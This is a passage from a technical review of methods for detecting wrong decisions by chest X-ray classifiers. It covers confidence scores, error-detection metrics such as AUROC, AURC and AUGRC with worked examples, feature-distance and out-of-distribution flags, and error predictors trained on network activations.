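g = |p(x) − p(x̃)|.

A large gap counts as low confidence. Chapagai and colleagues computed this gap for every decision. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) extends the idea to five fixed versions of each radiograph, including a mirrored one and slight rotations, and uses the standard deviation of the five outputs as the score. Mirroring puts the heart on the wrong side, and *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) cautions that some networks do worse on flipped images if they were trained without them or if the target is highly asymmetric. Chapagai and colleagues did train with random flips.

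The gap between the two probabilities is also hard to interpret. The odds triple between 0.01 and 0.03 but barely change between 0.50 and 0.52, though both gaps are 0.02. For missed findings, which mostly have low probabilities, the difference between the two logits might be the better score. Mirroring also leaves shortcuts such as chest drains visible, so a network that recognises pneumothorax by the drain will likely give both images similar probabilities.

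| Score | Runs per radiograph | Extra training | Who can compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, entropy | 1 | None | Anyone who receives the probability |
| Margin | 1 | None | Anyone who also knows the threshold |
| Mirrored copy | 2 | None, if training included flips | Anyone who can submit a second image |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 to 50 | None, if the network has dropout | The developer |
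| Ensemble | 1 per network | A full training for each added network | The developer |

Bernhardt and colleagues warn that earlier work unfairly compared Monte Carlo dropout with the highest probability of a network trained without dropout. Any improvement could have come from the different training rather than the repeated runs. Bernhardt and colleagues trained all their networks with dropout, including those for the baseline.

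### Three measures on eight decisions

Suppose that a classifier makes eight decisions which, in falling order of confidence, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong.

The error-detection AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong decision in which the right decision has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half a pair. Five right and three wrong decisions make 15 pairs. The wrong decision in fourth place ranks below three of the right ones, and the other two wrong decisions rank below all five. That gives 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 pairs in the correct order, and an AUROC of 13/15 = 0.867.

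In a risk-coverage curve, the score determines which decisions are accepted, starting with the most confident. Coverage is the share of all decisions that are accepted, and risk is the share of accepted decisions that are wrong.

| Decisions accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.286 | 0.375 |

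The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the bottom row, 0.160. Lower is better.

The false-positive rate at a fixed true-positive rate describes the filter at a single cut-off. A "positive" here is a correct decision, whether or not the patient has the disease. Bernhardt and colleagues set the cut-off so that the filter accepts 80% of the correct decisions, then report the share of errors it also accepts. In the example, the filter reaches 80% after accepting four of the five correct decisions and one of the three errors, so the false-positive rate is 1/3. At this cut-off, the filter wrongly flags 20% of the correct decisions and misses a third of the errors.

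Published AURC values are not always comparable, because papers calculate the area differently. Jaeger and colleagues' formula joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.136 instead of 0.160 for the same eight decisions. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) also divides the area by the width of the range from 1/n to 1, which gives 0.156. With thousands of decisions these differences are tiny, but tied scores can still matter. Gogulapati averages over all possible orders of the tied decisions, so the order of rows in a file can't affect the result.

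*Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment* (2019) uses a different measure, the ordinary classification AUC on the films that remain after the software rejects the most uncertain ones. That AUC rose by 8% to 0.91 with under 25% of films rejected. The increase shows that the rejected films were hard to classify, but it doesn't show how many wrong decisions the rejection caught, because classification AUC involves no decision threshold.

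### Accuracy and ranking in one number

The AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the quality of the score. With a random score, the accepted decisions have on average the same error rate as all the decisions, so the AURC equals that rate, 0.375 in the example. Even a perfect order, with all five right decisions first, gives 0.103 rather than 0, because the three errors are included once all decisions are accepted. A classifier that errs 5% of the time has an AURC of 0.05 with a random score, which is far better than 0.160 even though the score is useless for finding errors.

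Bernhardt and colleagues prefer the AUROC, together with the false-positive rate at 80%. They argue that an ensemble could get a lower risk-coverage curve just by making fewer mistakes, and a reader would wrongly conclude that its confidence was better at detecting mistakes.

Jaeger and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Methods such as dropout or ensembles change which decisions are wrong, so each method creates its own test set, and one that damages the classifier may add errors that are easy to detect. If the sixth of the eight decisions turns from right to wrong, the classifier is worse, but the AUROC rises from 0.867 to 15/16 = 0.938, while the AURC correctly gets worse, from 0.160 to 0.214. Because the goal is fewer silent failures, Jaeger and colleagues want a single measure that includes both the errors a method prevents and the errors it detects.

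ConfidNet, a small extra network that estimates confidence from a classifier's activations, had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on two collections of small photographs. But dropout had made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better (lower) AURC, with 0.067 against ConfidNet's 0.073 on the harder collection.

Much of this dispute doesn't apply to a flag added to a frozen classifier, because the classifier's decisions don't change. Every score is tested on the same errors, so no method can gain from an easier test set, and AUROC is a fair comparison. This is no longer true when the baseline is an ensemble or an average over dropout runs, and a study that includes those should also report the sensitivity and specificity of each version. Even averaging a radiograph with its mirror image, as Chapagai and colleagues did before making their decisions, creates a slightly different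 classifier.

### Attempts to correct AURC

An early correction, excess AURC, subtracts the AURC that a perfect order would give. In the example this leaves 0.160 − 0.103 = 0.056. Excess AURC still depends on accuracy. For a random score, it is about 0.05 when 5% of many decisions are wrong and about 0.29 when 37.5% are. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which is about identifying molecules, divides the excess by the difference between the AURCs of a random and a perfect order. The resulting relative AURC is 0 for a perfect order and 1 on average for a random one, whatever the accuracy. In the example it is 0.21.

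Neither version changes how much each error counts. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that the AURC is a weighted error rate in which the weight depends only on rank. Among n decisions, an error in place j from the top adds

(1/n) · (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n).

The three errors in the example add 0.111, 0.033 and 0.016, so the error in fourth place accounts for 69% of the total. An error in first place would add 0.340. The imbalance is greater in a large sample. Among 9,275 decisions, the most confident error counts about ten times as much as an error of average weight.

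Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting a flaw. Jaeger, who had recommended the AURC two years earlier, is one of them. They propose to divide the accepted errors by all decisions, and not just by the accepted ones. The area under this new curve, the AUGRC, is the share of all decisions that are wrong and get through the filter, averaged over all cut-offs. With a for accuracy,

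AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

For the eight decisions, this is (2/15)(5/8)(3/8) + ½(3/8)² = 0.102. The table compares the measures on four orders, where R is a right decision and W is a wrong one.

| Order, most confident first | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R R R W R R W W | 5/8 | 0.867 | 0.160 | 0.102 |
| R R R W R W W W | 4/8 | 0.938 | 0.214 | 0.141 |
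| W R R R R R W W | 5/8 | 0.667 | 0.389 | 0.148 |
| R R R W W W R R | 5/8 | 0.600 | 0.244 | 0.164 |

The worse classifier in the second row gets a better AUROC but not a better AUGRC. The third and fourth rows have the same accuracy, and the third has more pairs in the correct order, but its one confident error gives it a much worse AURC. Its AURC of 0.389 is even worse than the 0.375 that a random order would get on average. The AUGRC, like the AUROC, is better for the third row than for the fourth.

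The choice of metric affects published rankings. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image collections, and on five of them the top three changed when they replaced the AURC with the AUGRC. In one comparison, the AURC ranked a method above another with better accuracy and AUROC, because the better method made a few very confident errors. Those errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Chest radiographs with labels extracted from reports probably have the same problem.

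Counting confident errors heavily can still be justified. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps the excess AURC because its method is meant for low coverage, which the AUGRC weights less. The two measures ranked the methods in that paper similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. Software that reports normal films without a radiologist also works at low coverage, because it clears only the films it is surest about. An error among those films matters more than one among films that a radiologist will read anyway.

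A frozen classifier's accuracy is fixed, so the AUGRC ranks flags in the same order as the AUROC. It adds information only when accuracy varies. Its value also depends on how the area is calculated. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) points out that summing the curve's values, instead of joining its points with straight lines, adds a small amount that can reverse a comparison between classifiers. For the eight decisions, the sum gives 0.125 instead of 0.102.

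The AUROC, the AURC and the AUGRC do not measure how harmful an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that two systems can have the same AURC even if one assigns high confidence to its serious errors and the other only to its minor ones. The proof covers every measure that depends only on the order of right and wrong decisions, including the AUROC and the AUGRC. If a missed pneumothorax and a false positive swap places in the confidence ranking, all three measures stay the same.

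### Comparing a flag with the baseline

A developer should compute the AUROC separately for each finding and each kind of call. Pooling findings can inflate it, just as pooling hospitals inflated the AUC of the pneumonia network. Suppose the classifier makes 100 positive calls for each of two findings, and 20 are wrong for the first finding and 80 for the second. A score based only on the finding's name could rank every call for the first finding as more trustworthy than every call for the second. The trusted half would then contain 80 of the 100 right calls and 20 of the 100 wrong ones. The score's pooled AUROC would be (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80, even though its AUROC within each finding is 0.5.

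A good AUROC doesn't settle whether a new signal is useful, either. The signal may just repeat what the margin already contains. Chapagai and colleagues tested for this by fitting two logistic regressions, one on the margin and the mirror gap,

s = σ(β₀ + β₁|m| + β₂g),

where σ is the sigmoid function, and one with the new signal as a third term. The gain in AUROC from the first to the second is what the signal adds. They fitted both on half of the test patients from the training hospital and measured the gain on the other half and at two other sites, so that no patient counted in both steps. The same procedure would work for any signal computed from the activations. The margin alone, for comparison, had an AUROC of between 0.61 and 0.69 for positive calls, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

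The number of errors limits the precision of such a comparison. Chapagai and colleagues computed an AUROC only where they had at least 20 right and 20 wrong decisions, but most of their 95% intervals for single findings were still about 0.2 wide. They got these intervals by resampling patients with replacement 1,000 times and recomputing the result each time. Resampling whole patients matters because films of the same person tend to produce the same mistake.

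### Ten thousand films

A flag with a respectable AUROC can still create a lot of extra reading. Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 10,000 films, 300 of which show a pneumothorax, and a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive calls | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Negative calls | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |

The 60 misses are among 9,275 negative calls, a rate of one in 155. Suppose a flag catches half of them and wrongly marks 10% of the correct negative calls. It then marks 30 + 921.5, or about 952 films, and a radiologist who rereads them finds one missed pneumothorax in every 32. That is about five times the rate expected by chance, since 952 negative films picked at random would contain about six misses. The unflagged films still contain 30 misses, or one in 277.

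With a single cut-off, this flag has an AUROC of (1 + 0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.70. A flag that catches 90% of the misses and wrongly marks 50% of the correct calls has the same AUROC, but it sends back about 4,660 films to catch 54 misses, or one miss in every 86 films. For one in ten marked films to be a miss, a flag that catches half of the misses could wrongly mark at most 2.9% of the correct calls.

The yield also depends on how common the disease is, which the AUROC doesn't show. At the 0.38% prevalence in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, the first flag would have the same AUROC of 0.70, but four of the about 950 films it marked would be misses.

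The AURC, where lower is better, is even harder to interpret here because it depends on how often the calls are wrong. A random score on the negative calls has an AURC of about 0.0065 because misses are rare. This looks better than the AURC of about 0.30 for a perfect score on the positive calls, two thirds of which are wrong.

One in 32 marked films has a missed pneumothorax, so rereading them is worthwhile if a miss is more than 32 times as bad as the burden of a second look. If a miss is more than 277 times as bad, the hospital should reread the unmarked films too. The flag therefore helps choose which films to reread only when a miss is between 32 and 277 times as bad as that burden.

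An activation-based flag has to find more misses than the margin does for the same amount of reading. If 30 of the 60 misses are among the 952 negative calls with the smallest margins, the new flag should find clearly more than 30 in the 952 negative calls it ranks as least reliable. With only 60 misses, a count of 30 can vary by about four in either direction by chance, so even 10,000 films may be too few to confirm a small improvement.

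## Flags based on distances between feature vectors

The feature vector behind a decision holds a thousand or more numbers, which the margin reduces to one. The simplest way to use the full vector is to compare it with those of the training images and flag the decisions on any radiograph whose vector is far from all of them. This requires no collection of known errors and no change to the classifier. However, distance measures how unusual a radiograph is, so it can't directly show whether a decision is wrong.

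### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance treats all features alike, although a change of one unit may be routine for one feature and very rare for another. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring each change relative to the spread of the training data.

1. Choose a layer, run the training images through the network, and average each of the layer's maps over all positions. Each image then gives one vector z.
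2. Compute the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
3. Compute z for the new image in the same way, and from it the distance d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).
4. Flag the image if d exceeds a cut-off, such as the value that 95% of ordinary images stay below.

Take two unrelated features that both have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The formula becomes

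d = √((x/2)² + (y/0.5)²).

The point (3, 0) scores 1.5 and the point (0, 1.5) scores 3, even though the first point is farther away in ordinary distance (3 against 1.5). The second point scores higher because a value of 1.5 is three standard deviations from the mean for the second feature, while a value of 3 is common for the first.

The covariance matrix also helps detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) scores 1.03 and the point (1, −1) scores 4.47, because the two features rarely move in opposite directions.

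Some papers, including Anthony and Kamnitsas, leave out the square root, while *AT-CXR* (2025), a triage system for chest radiographs, keeps it. For a single layer, this choice doesn't change the ranking. *AT-CXR* computes the distance using radiomics features, which are predefined measurements of the image, so it doesn't need access to a classifier's activations.

The usual version for classifiers comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). Each class has its own mean, all classes share one covariance matrix, and the score is the distance to the nearest class mean. Sharing the matrix helps with rare findings. With 1,024 features, the matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, and one estimated from 1,024 or fewer training images can't be inverted. Chest X-ray classes also overlap, since one film can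 show several findings. The developer can treat each finding separately, with one mean for films that have it and another for films that don't.

Lee and colleagues justify the method algebraically. If the features of each class follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance for every class, then the correct class probabilities have exactly the form that a softmax layer computes. A network's use of a softmax layer doesn't imply that its features are distributed this way, and the paper claims only that the features of a trained network might be.

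The same algebra reveals a limit. Let d₁ be the distance to the mean of films with a finding and d₀ the distance to the mean of films without it. Under the normal model, the log-odds of the finding are

½(d₀² − d₁²) + constant.

Subtracting one distance from the other cancels the squared terms in z and leaves a weighted sum of the features, like the logit. If the model holds, the difference therefore gives the same information as the classifier's output, and only the distance from both classes at once can add to it.

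### Nearest neighbours and TrustScore

Real feature vectors may not follow a normal distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested whether the features of a photograph classifier were normally distributed, and no class passed. Their alternative doesn't assume any particular distribution. It scales the training vectors and the new image's vector to length 1, then measures the straight-line distance from the new vector to the k-th nearest training vector. They used k = 50 for photographs in ten classes and k = 200 for photographs in a hundred. With a larger k, a few unusual training images can't make an unusual test image look typical.

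The two distances were compared on the same network with five collections of foreign images, with each cut-off set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs. The Mahalanobis check also accepted 38% of the foreign images on average, and the nearest-neighbour check accepted 29%. The Mahalanobis results varied far more between collections, with 6% of the images accepted in one and 84% in another. However, the nearest-neighbour check needs more storage. At four bytes per number, vectors of 1,024 numbers for all 224,316 CheXpert images take up about 0.9 gigabytes, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs only the means and one matrix.

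Neither distance takes account of the decision under test. TrustScore does. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define it as

(distance to the nearest example of any other class) / (distance to the nearest example of the predicted class).

Suppose the classifier calls a film negative for effusion. The nearest training film with effusion is 3 units away, and the nearest one without effusion is 4 units away. The score is the first distance divided by the second, or 3/4 = 0.75. A score below 1 means that the film is closer to the opposite class than to the predicted one. Before computing distances, the method removes from each class a chosen fraction of examples in sparsely populated regions, since these may be outliers.

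That step doesn't remove a mislabelled film whose feature vector lies close to many others. Extracting labels from reports leaves some films like this, and a single one can determine the fraction's numerator or denominator. The released code can also drop examples whose neighbours disagree with their label, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test that option.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a high TrustScore means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. They point out that this doesn't guarantee finding errors, because even the best possible classifier will often be wrong where the classes are hard to tell apart. In their experiments, TrustScore beat the classifier's own confidence when there were few or moderately many features, but performed less well when there were many. Bernhardt and colleagues got weak results with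 it on pneumonia radiographs.

### Detecting unusual chest radiographs

Distances work very well for flagging images that should never have reached the classifier. In *FRODO*, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) trained a 50-layer network to detect emphysema on 38,353 frontal films from the NIH, 854 of them positive. They fitted a single distribution to the activations of all training films, regardless of label, so that they didn't have to fit one to the few positive films alone. The test set combined 21,176 other NIH films with 14,821 images from their own hospital that the classifier should reject. These were lateral chest films, radiographs of heads, limbs and abdomens, and frontal films that were very noisy or cut off much of the lungs.

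Mahalanobis distance separated unusual images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.80 for the classifier's highest probability. These figures do not measure how well either score separates wrong decisions from right ones. The middle of the five layers worked best. Lateral films were the hardest to reject, but the method still caught 90% of them. At a cut-off that caught 99% of all unsuitable images, many of the frontal films the method wrongly rejected had poor framing, artefacts or foreign objects.

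The 0.99 probably overstates the method's performance somewhat, because all the ordinary films came from the NIH and all the unsuitable ones from another hospital, a limitation Çallı and colleagues acknowledge. Zech and colleagues showed that a network can easily recognise NIH films, so part of the distance may reflect the source of the image.

In *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023) trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH chest X-rays and tested it on images from other collections: hand radiographs of children, radiographs of arms and shoulders, and a mixture of other body parts. Such images reach chest classifiers when someone enters the wrong body part in the file. The plain classifier could not reject an image and assigned a lung disease to all of them. Mahalanobis distance, computed from the last hidden layer, detected these images with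 an average AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.726 for the highest logit.

The paper's own method, in-distribution voting, did better still at 0.999, but it doesn't use distances. It adds 3,088 outside images to the training set, half of them photographs and half radiographs of other body parts, and trains the network to make all fifteen outputs negative on them. One output is for "no finding", so a healthy chest film should still have one positive output. The check accepts an image if at least one output exceeds its own threshold. Classification stayed about as good, with a mean AUROC of 0.833 compared with 0.830 before. The method requires retraining, so a developer can't add it to a frozen classifier. It also wouldn't help with a missed pneumothorax, because the higher the "no finding" output is on that film, the more easily the film passes the check.

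The results are much weaker when the unusual image is still a proper chest film. In Anthony and Kamnitsas's pacemaker experiment, Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer had an AUROC of 0.571, slightly worse than the 0.584 obtained using the highest predicted probability. The best layer reached 0.751, but they found that layer by testing every layer on the pacemaker films. The network trained only on men gave similar results for films of women.

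| Images to detect | Layer | Distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong views and body parts, poor films (Çallı and colleagues) | Middle | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Other body parts (Wollek and colleagues) | Last hidden | 0.982 | 0.726 |
| Pacemakers (Anthony and Kamnitsas) | Last hidden | 0.571 | 0.584 |
| Pacemakers (Anthony and Kamnitsas) | Best in hindsight | 0.751 | 0.584 |
| Women (Anthony and Kamnitsas) | Last hidden | 0.556 | 0.570 |
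| Women (Anthony and Kamnitsas) | Best in hindsight | 0.722 | 0.570 |

The best layer depends on the irregularity, and nobody knows in advance which artefacts a hospital will produce, so a developer can't choose one layer and keep it. Besides the grey squares, which covered 5% to 10% of the image, Anthony and Kamnitsas pasted white rings onto films, and detection of the rings peaked at a different layer. Lee and colleagues had proposed a weighted sum of the distances from all layers, with weights learned from sample images of the kind to be detected. The best weights for squares made the detection of rings worse, and vice versa.

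Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running several detectors side by side. They divided the network into four parts by depth, standardised the distances within each part so that no layer dominated, and flagged an image if any of the four sums was too high. On the pacemaker and female-patient tasks together, this gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of unusual and ordinary images classified correctly) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. They tuned the four cut-offs to these two tasks and present the result as an upper bound. A simpler change, leaving the last hidden layer out of an unweighted sum, raised the AUROC for pacemakers from 0.645 to 0.714.

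The last hidden layer can be a reasonable choice. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks with several kinds of medical images, the distance from that layer alone ranked fourth among the methods compared. *OpenMIBOOD* also describes ViM, a method that combines the logits with information that the network discards between the feature vector and the logits. Such information could lie in the 1,010 or more directions in which the feature vector can change without affecting any score. However, ViM's consistent gains were on everyday photographs.

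### From unusual images to wrong decisions

None of these experiments counted wrong decisions. Johnsen and Remonato, in *SafetyCage* (2024), applied Mahalanobis distance to wrong decisions, though on handwritten digits and small photographs rather than radiographs. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to each layer's activations on the training images that the network had classified correctly. For a new image, they measured the distance at each layer from the predicted class's distribution. They converted each distance into a p-value, the chance of a distance at least that large if the prediction is right, and combined the p-values of several layers into one.

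The digit classifier misclassified 196 of 10,000 test images. With the best cut-off, the method flagged 117 of these errors and 526 correct decisions, so about 18% of its flags were justified. It used only the last hidden layer, and adding other layers didn't improve the result. The best cut-off was a p-value of about 0.00000000002 instead of the usual 0.05, which suggests that the normal distribution fitted the activations badly.

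When the same small network was trained on photographs, it was right only 49% of the time, and the flags became no better than guesses. Errors on the digits tended to lie at the edges of the classes, whereas the photograph classes overlapped and the errors lay in the middle of them. In a follow-up, *SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (2025), Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues replaced the method with a more flexible one and found that the output layer was the most valuable for detecting errors and that earlier layers didn't necessarily add anything.

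Chest radiographs probably resemble the photographs more than the digits. Even on films from its own hospital, the NIH-trained classifier of Chapagai and colleagues scored a film without a finding higher than a film with one in about one in six such pairs, so the two classes overlap at least in the direction that the logit measures.

To see how overlap between groups affects a distance, suppose that one feature separates films with a finding from films without it. The two groups are the same size, and the feature is normally distributed in each with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 without the finding and 2 with it, and the threshold is halfway between them at 1.

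| Film | Value | Call | Distance to nearest class mean | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the finding | 2.0 | Positive, wrong | 0 | 1.0 |
| Without the finding | 1.1 | Positive, wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Without the finding | −2.5 | Negative, right | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| With the finding | 0.0 | Negative, wrong | 0 | 1.0 |
| With the finding | 2.2 | Positive, right | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first and fourth films lie exactly at the centre of the wrong class, so no distance could mark them as unusual. The third film is the most unusual of the five, but the decision on it is the safest. Over all films in this model, 16% of the decisions are wrong. The margin detects these errors with an AUROC of about 0.80, while the distance to the nearest class mean has an AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance. The classifier's AUROC for the finding itself would be 0.92 in this example, which is generous.

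The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes predictions that are uncertain because the image doesn't match the training data from those that are uncertain because the classes overlap, even though the image is of a familiar kind. More training data can reduce the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. A distance between feature vectors can flag only the first kind. It should therefore help most at a hospital that sends the classifier many films unlike the training set, and least at one whose films resemble the training set and whose errors mostly involve faint or ambiguous findings.

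### What the feature vector leaves out

A distance also can't detect anything the feature vector doesn't contain. Averaging over positions weakens small signs of disease. If a lesion affects only one of the 100 positions in the last feature maps of a DenseNet-121, the feature vector changes by a hundredth of the change at that position.

A Mahalanobis distance computed from many features is poor at detecting a change in only a few of them, even when the change is large. Suppose that 1,024 features vary independently and follow normal distributions. The squared distance of an ordinary film then averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. A lesion that shifts one feature by five standard deviations adds only about 25 on average. The distance would detect such films with an AUROC of about 0.65, although the affected feature alone would identify them almost perfectly.

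*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) tested the loss directly in five large pretrained vision transformers. A simple classifier trained on each network's summary vector couldn't tell altered films from clean ones when the artificial change covered less than 1% of the film. The same kind of classifier trained on the networks' local patch vectors could do so almost perfectly, so the information was still in the activations but was lost in the summary vector. A thin line of pleura at the top of the lung may well cover less than 1% of the film.

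Training may also remove information about blur and sensor noise from the embedding, so Halimi and colleagues described each image by its spatial frequencies instead of its activations. A Fourier transform splits the image into coarse and fine patterns, and averaging the strength of all patterns of equal fineness gives a short profile. They grouped images with similarly shaped profiles and pooled all groups of fewer than ten images as outliers.

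They then trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert for each of three findings and tested it on films from three other sources. In each of the nine tests, they compared the classifier's AUROC on the outliers with its AUROC on all films. In seven tests, the AUROC was lower on the outliers from the frequency profiles, by as much as 0.209. On the outliers that Lee and colleagues' method picked, it was lower in five tests and higher in four, so a film's distance from the training data was a rather unreliable sign that the classifier would do badly on it.

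Halimi and colleagues report an average absolute difference of 0.103 for the frequency profiles and 0.077 for the distances. This measure gives equal credit for outliers on which the classifier does better than usual, which are no use as a warning. With the signs kept, the average differences are −0.086 and −0.025, so the frequency profiles lead by more.

The comparison still isn't a test of flags, because an AUROC within a group measures how well the classifier ranks films, not how many decisions are wrong, and there was no confidence baseline. On further films from CheXpert, the source of the training data, the classifier did about as well on the frequency outliers as on other films. The results also don't prove that the activations lack the relevant information. The feature vectors in the pneumonia study clearly contained information about the hospital, so a network can keep information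 about a nuisance variable, especially one that helps it predict the labels. Earlier layers may also keep information that the last layer has lost, as they did with the grey squares.

### Distance between a film and its rotated copies

A distance doesn't have to involve the training images. Shu and colleagues measure how far a film's embedding moves when they rotate the film, on the theory that an unstable embedding leads to unreliable decisions. Unlike the mirror gap, their augmentation-sensitivity risk score (ASRS) compares embeddings instead of outputs, and it takes them from RAD-DINO, a separate network that learned from chest radiographs without labels. RAD-DINO turns the original film into a vector z₀ of 768 numbers and its copies, rotated by −30°, −15°, 15° and 30°, into four more. The score is the sum of the four distances:

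s = ‖z₋₃₀ − z₀‖ + ‖z₋₁₅ − z₀‖ + ‖z₁₅ − z₀‖ + ‖z₃₀ − z₀‖.

Shu and colleagues computed the stability score for 42,918 frontal test films from MIMIC-CXR and divided the films into four groups, using the quartiles of a separate validation set as boundaries. They trained three classifiers to detect pneumothorax, effusion, edema and enlarged heart. In the least stable group, sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.3 lower than in the more stable groups, although the classifiers were more confident there on average. Shu and colleagues conclude that the score exposes overconfident errors that ordinary confidence measures miss. They propose that hospitals automatically accept the classifier's decisions for the more stable half of films and have doctors review the least stable quarter.

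The drop in recall was large and appeared with all three classifiers, but their AUROC for each finding was higher in the least stable quarter. For effusion, AUROC rose from 0.805 in the most stable quarter to 0.925 in the least stable quarter for the classifier built on RAD-DINO, and from 0.709 to 0.844 for a ResNet-50.

Both results make sense if the scores in that quarter are lower overall, as they were for edema on the Stanford films. More films with an effusion would then fall below the threshold, which Shu and colleagues fixed at 0.5 for every group. Lowering the threshold for the least stable quarter would recover some of the missed cases without anyone having to review individual films, and they mention adjusted thresholds as an option.

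The groups also differ in age, race and ethnicity. The average age was 53.9 years in the least stable quarter and 64.8 in the most stable one. The least stable quarter was 20% Black and 9% Hispanic, compared with 14% and 4% in the most stable quarter. Younger patients may have smaller effusions, or the classifier may have learned to give them lower scores. Shu and colleagues say that demographic differences can't fully explain the pattern, but they don't compare stable and unstable films among patients of the same age.

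The gap in recall remained when the analysis was repeated with the groups matched for how common each finding was. This check can't rule out much, because recall depends only on the films that have the finding, not on how many films lack it.

How common the findings are matters a great deal for a flag, however, and the published confidence values reveal it. The average confidence of a group is a weighted average of its films with and without the finding, so the three averages together give the share of films with the finding. For effusion and the classifier built on RAD-DINO, they are as follows:

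| | Most stable quarter | Least stable quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, all films | 0.770 | 0.906 |
| Average confidence, films with effusion | 0.790 | 0.781 |
| Average confidence, films without effusion | 0.760 | 0.915 |
| Implied share of films with effusion | 33% | 7% |

The other two classifiers imply nearly the same shares. If recall is 0.8 in the most stable quarter and 0.6 in the least stable one, the classifier misses about 7 effusions per 100 films in the first and 3 in the second. With recalls of 0.85 and 0.55, it would miss about 5 and 3. A doctor who reviewed the least stable quarter would therefore find fewer missed effusions per film than in the quarter that the proposal accepts without review. When an effusion is present, the classifier is more likely to miss it on an unstable film, but a flag has to find films on which the decision is wrong, and the least stable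 quarter contains fewer of them.

The score also applies to the whole film, so it gives the same warning for every finding, even if only the decision about the heart is wrong. It is computed from RAD-DINO's embeddings, but two of the three classifiers, the ResNet-50 and CXR-MAE, don't use RAD-DINO, and whatever makes RAD-DINO's embeddings unstable may not affect them. Unlike the nearest-neighbour method, the formula doesn't scale the embeddings to a common length, so a film with a longer vector can seem less stable merely because its numbers are larger.

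A practical advantage of using a separate network is that a hospital could compute the score alongside a commercial product whose activations it can't see. To show that this is worthwhile, researchers would have to rank the negative calls for one finding by the score and, separately, by the margin, then count the missed cases near the top of each list. Shu and colleagues report the average confidence for each group but not this comparison.

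## Error predictors trained on the activations

A distance between feature vectors measures how unusual a film is, but the classifier also makes many errors on ordinary films. A developer with labelled films can instead train a small second model to predict from the activations whether the classifier is wrong. This error predictor can learn only the kinds of error that occur in its training films.

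### The procedure

1. Freeze the classifier's weights and fix the threshold for each finding.
2. Collect labelled films from patients who were not in the classifier's training set. Divide these patients into three groups, to train the error predictor, choose its settings and test it.
3. Run the classifier on every film and store the logits and the activations of one or more layers, averaged over positions.
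4. For each finding, record whether the classifier's call agrees with the label.
5. Train a small model to predict the failures. The simplest choice is logistic regression, s = σ(a·h + b), where h holds the stored activations and s estimates the probability that the decision is wrong.
6. On the test patients, compare the predictor with the margin, separately for each finding and each kind of call.

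For a DenseNet-121, the stored file takes about 11 kilobytes per film. It holds the average activations after each of the four dense blocks, which come to 256 + 512 + 1,024 + 1,024 = 2,816 numbers, and the same file is used for all fourteen findings.

The developer has to set the threshold first because it determines which decisions count as wrong. If a hospital later changes the threshold, the stored activations remain valid, but the developer has to redo step 4 and retrain the predictor.

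Developers have to split the data by patient. To fit their combined scores, Chapagai and colleagues put 3,080 of the NIH test patients in one half and 3,081 in the other. The NIH collection has an average of 3.6 films per patient. If a developer split the films at random, a test film from a patient with four films would have a 7 in 8 chance of sharing its patient with a film in the training half. A model with a thousand inputs might then match the test film to that patient and repeat the answer from training.

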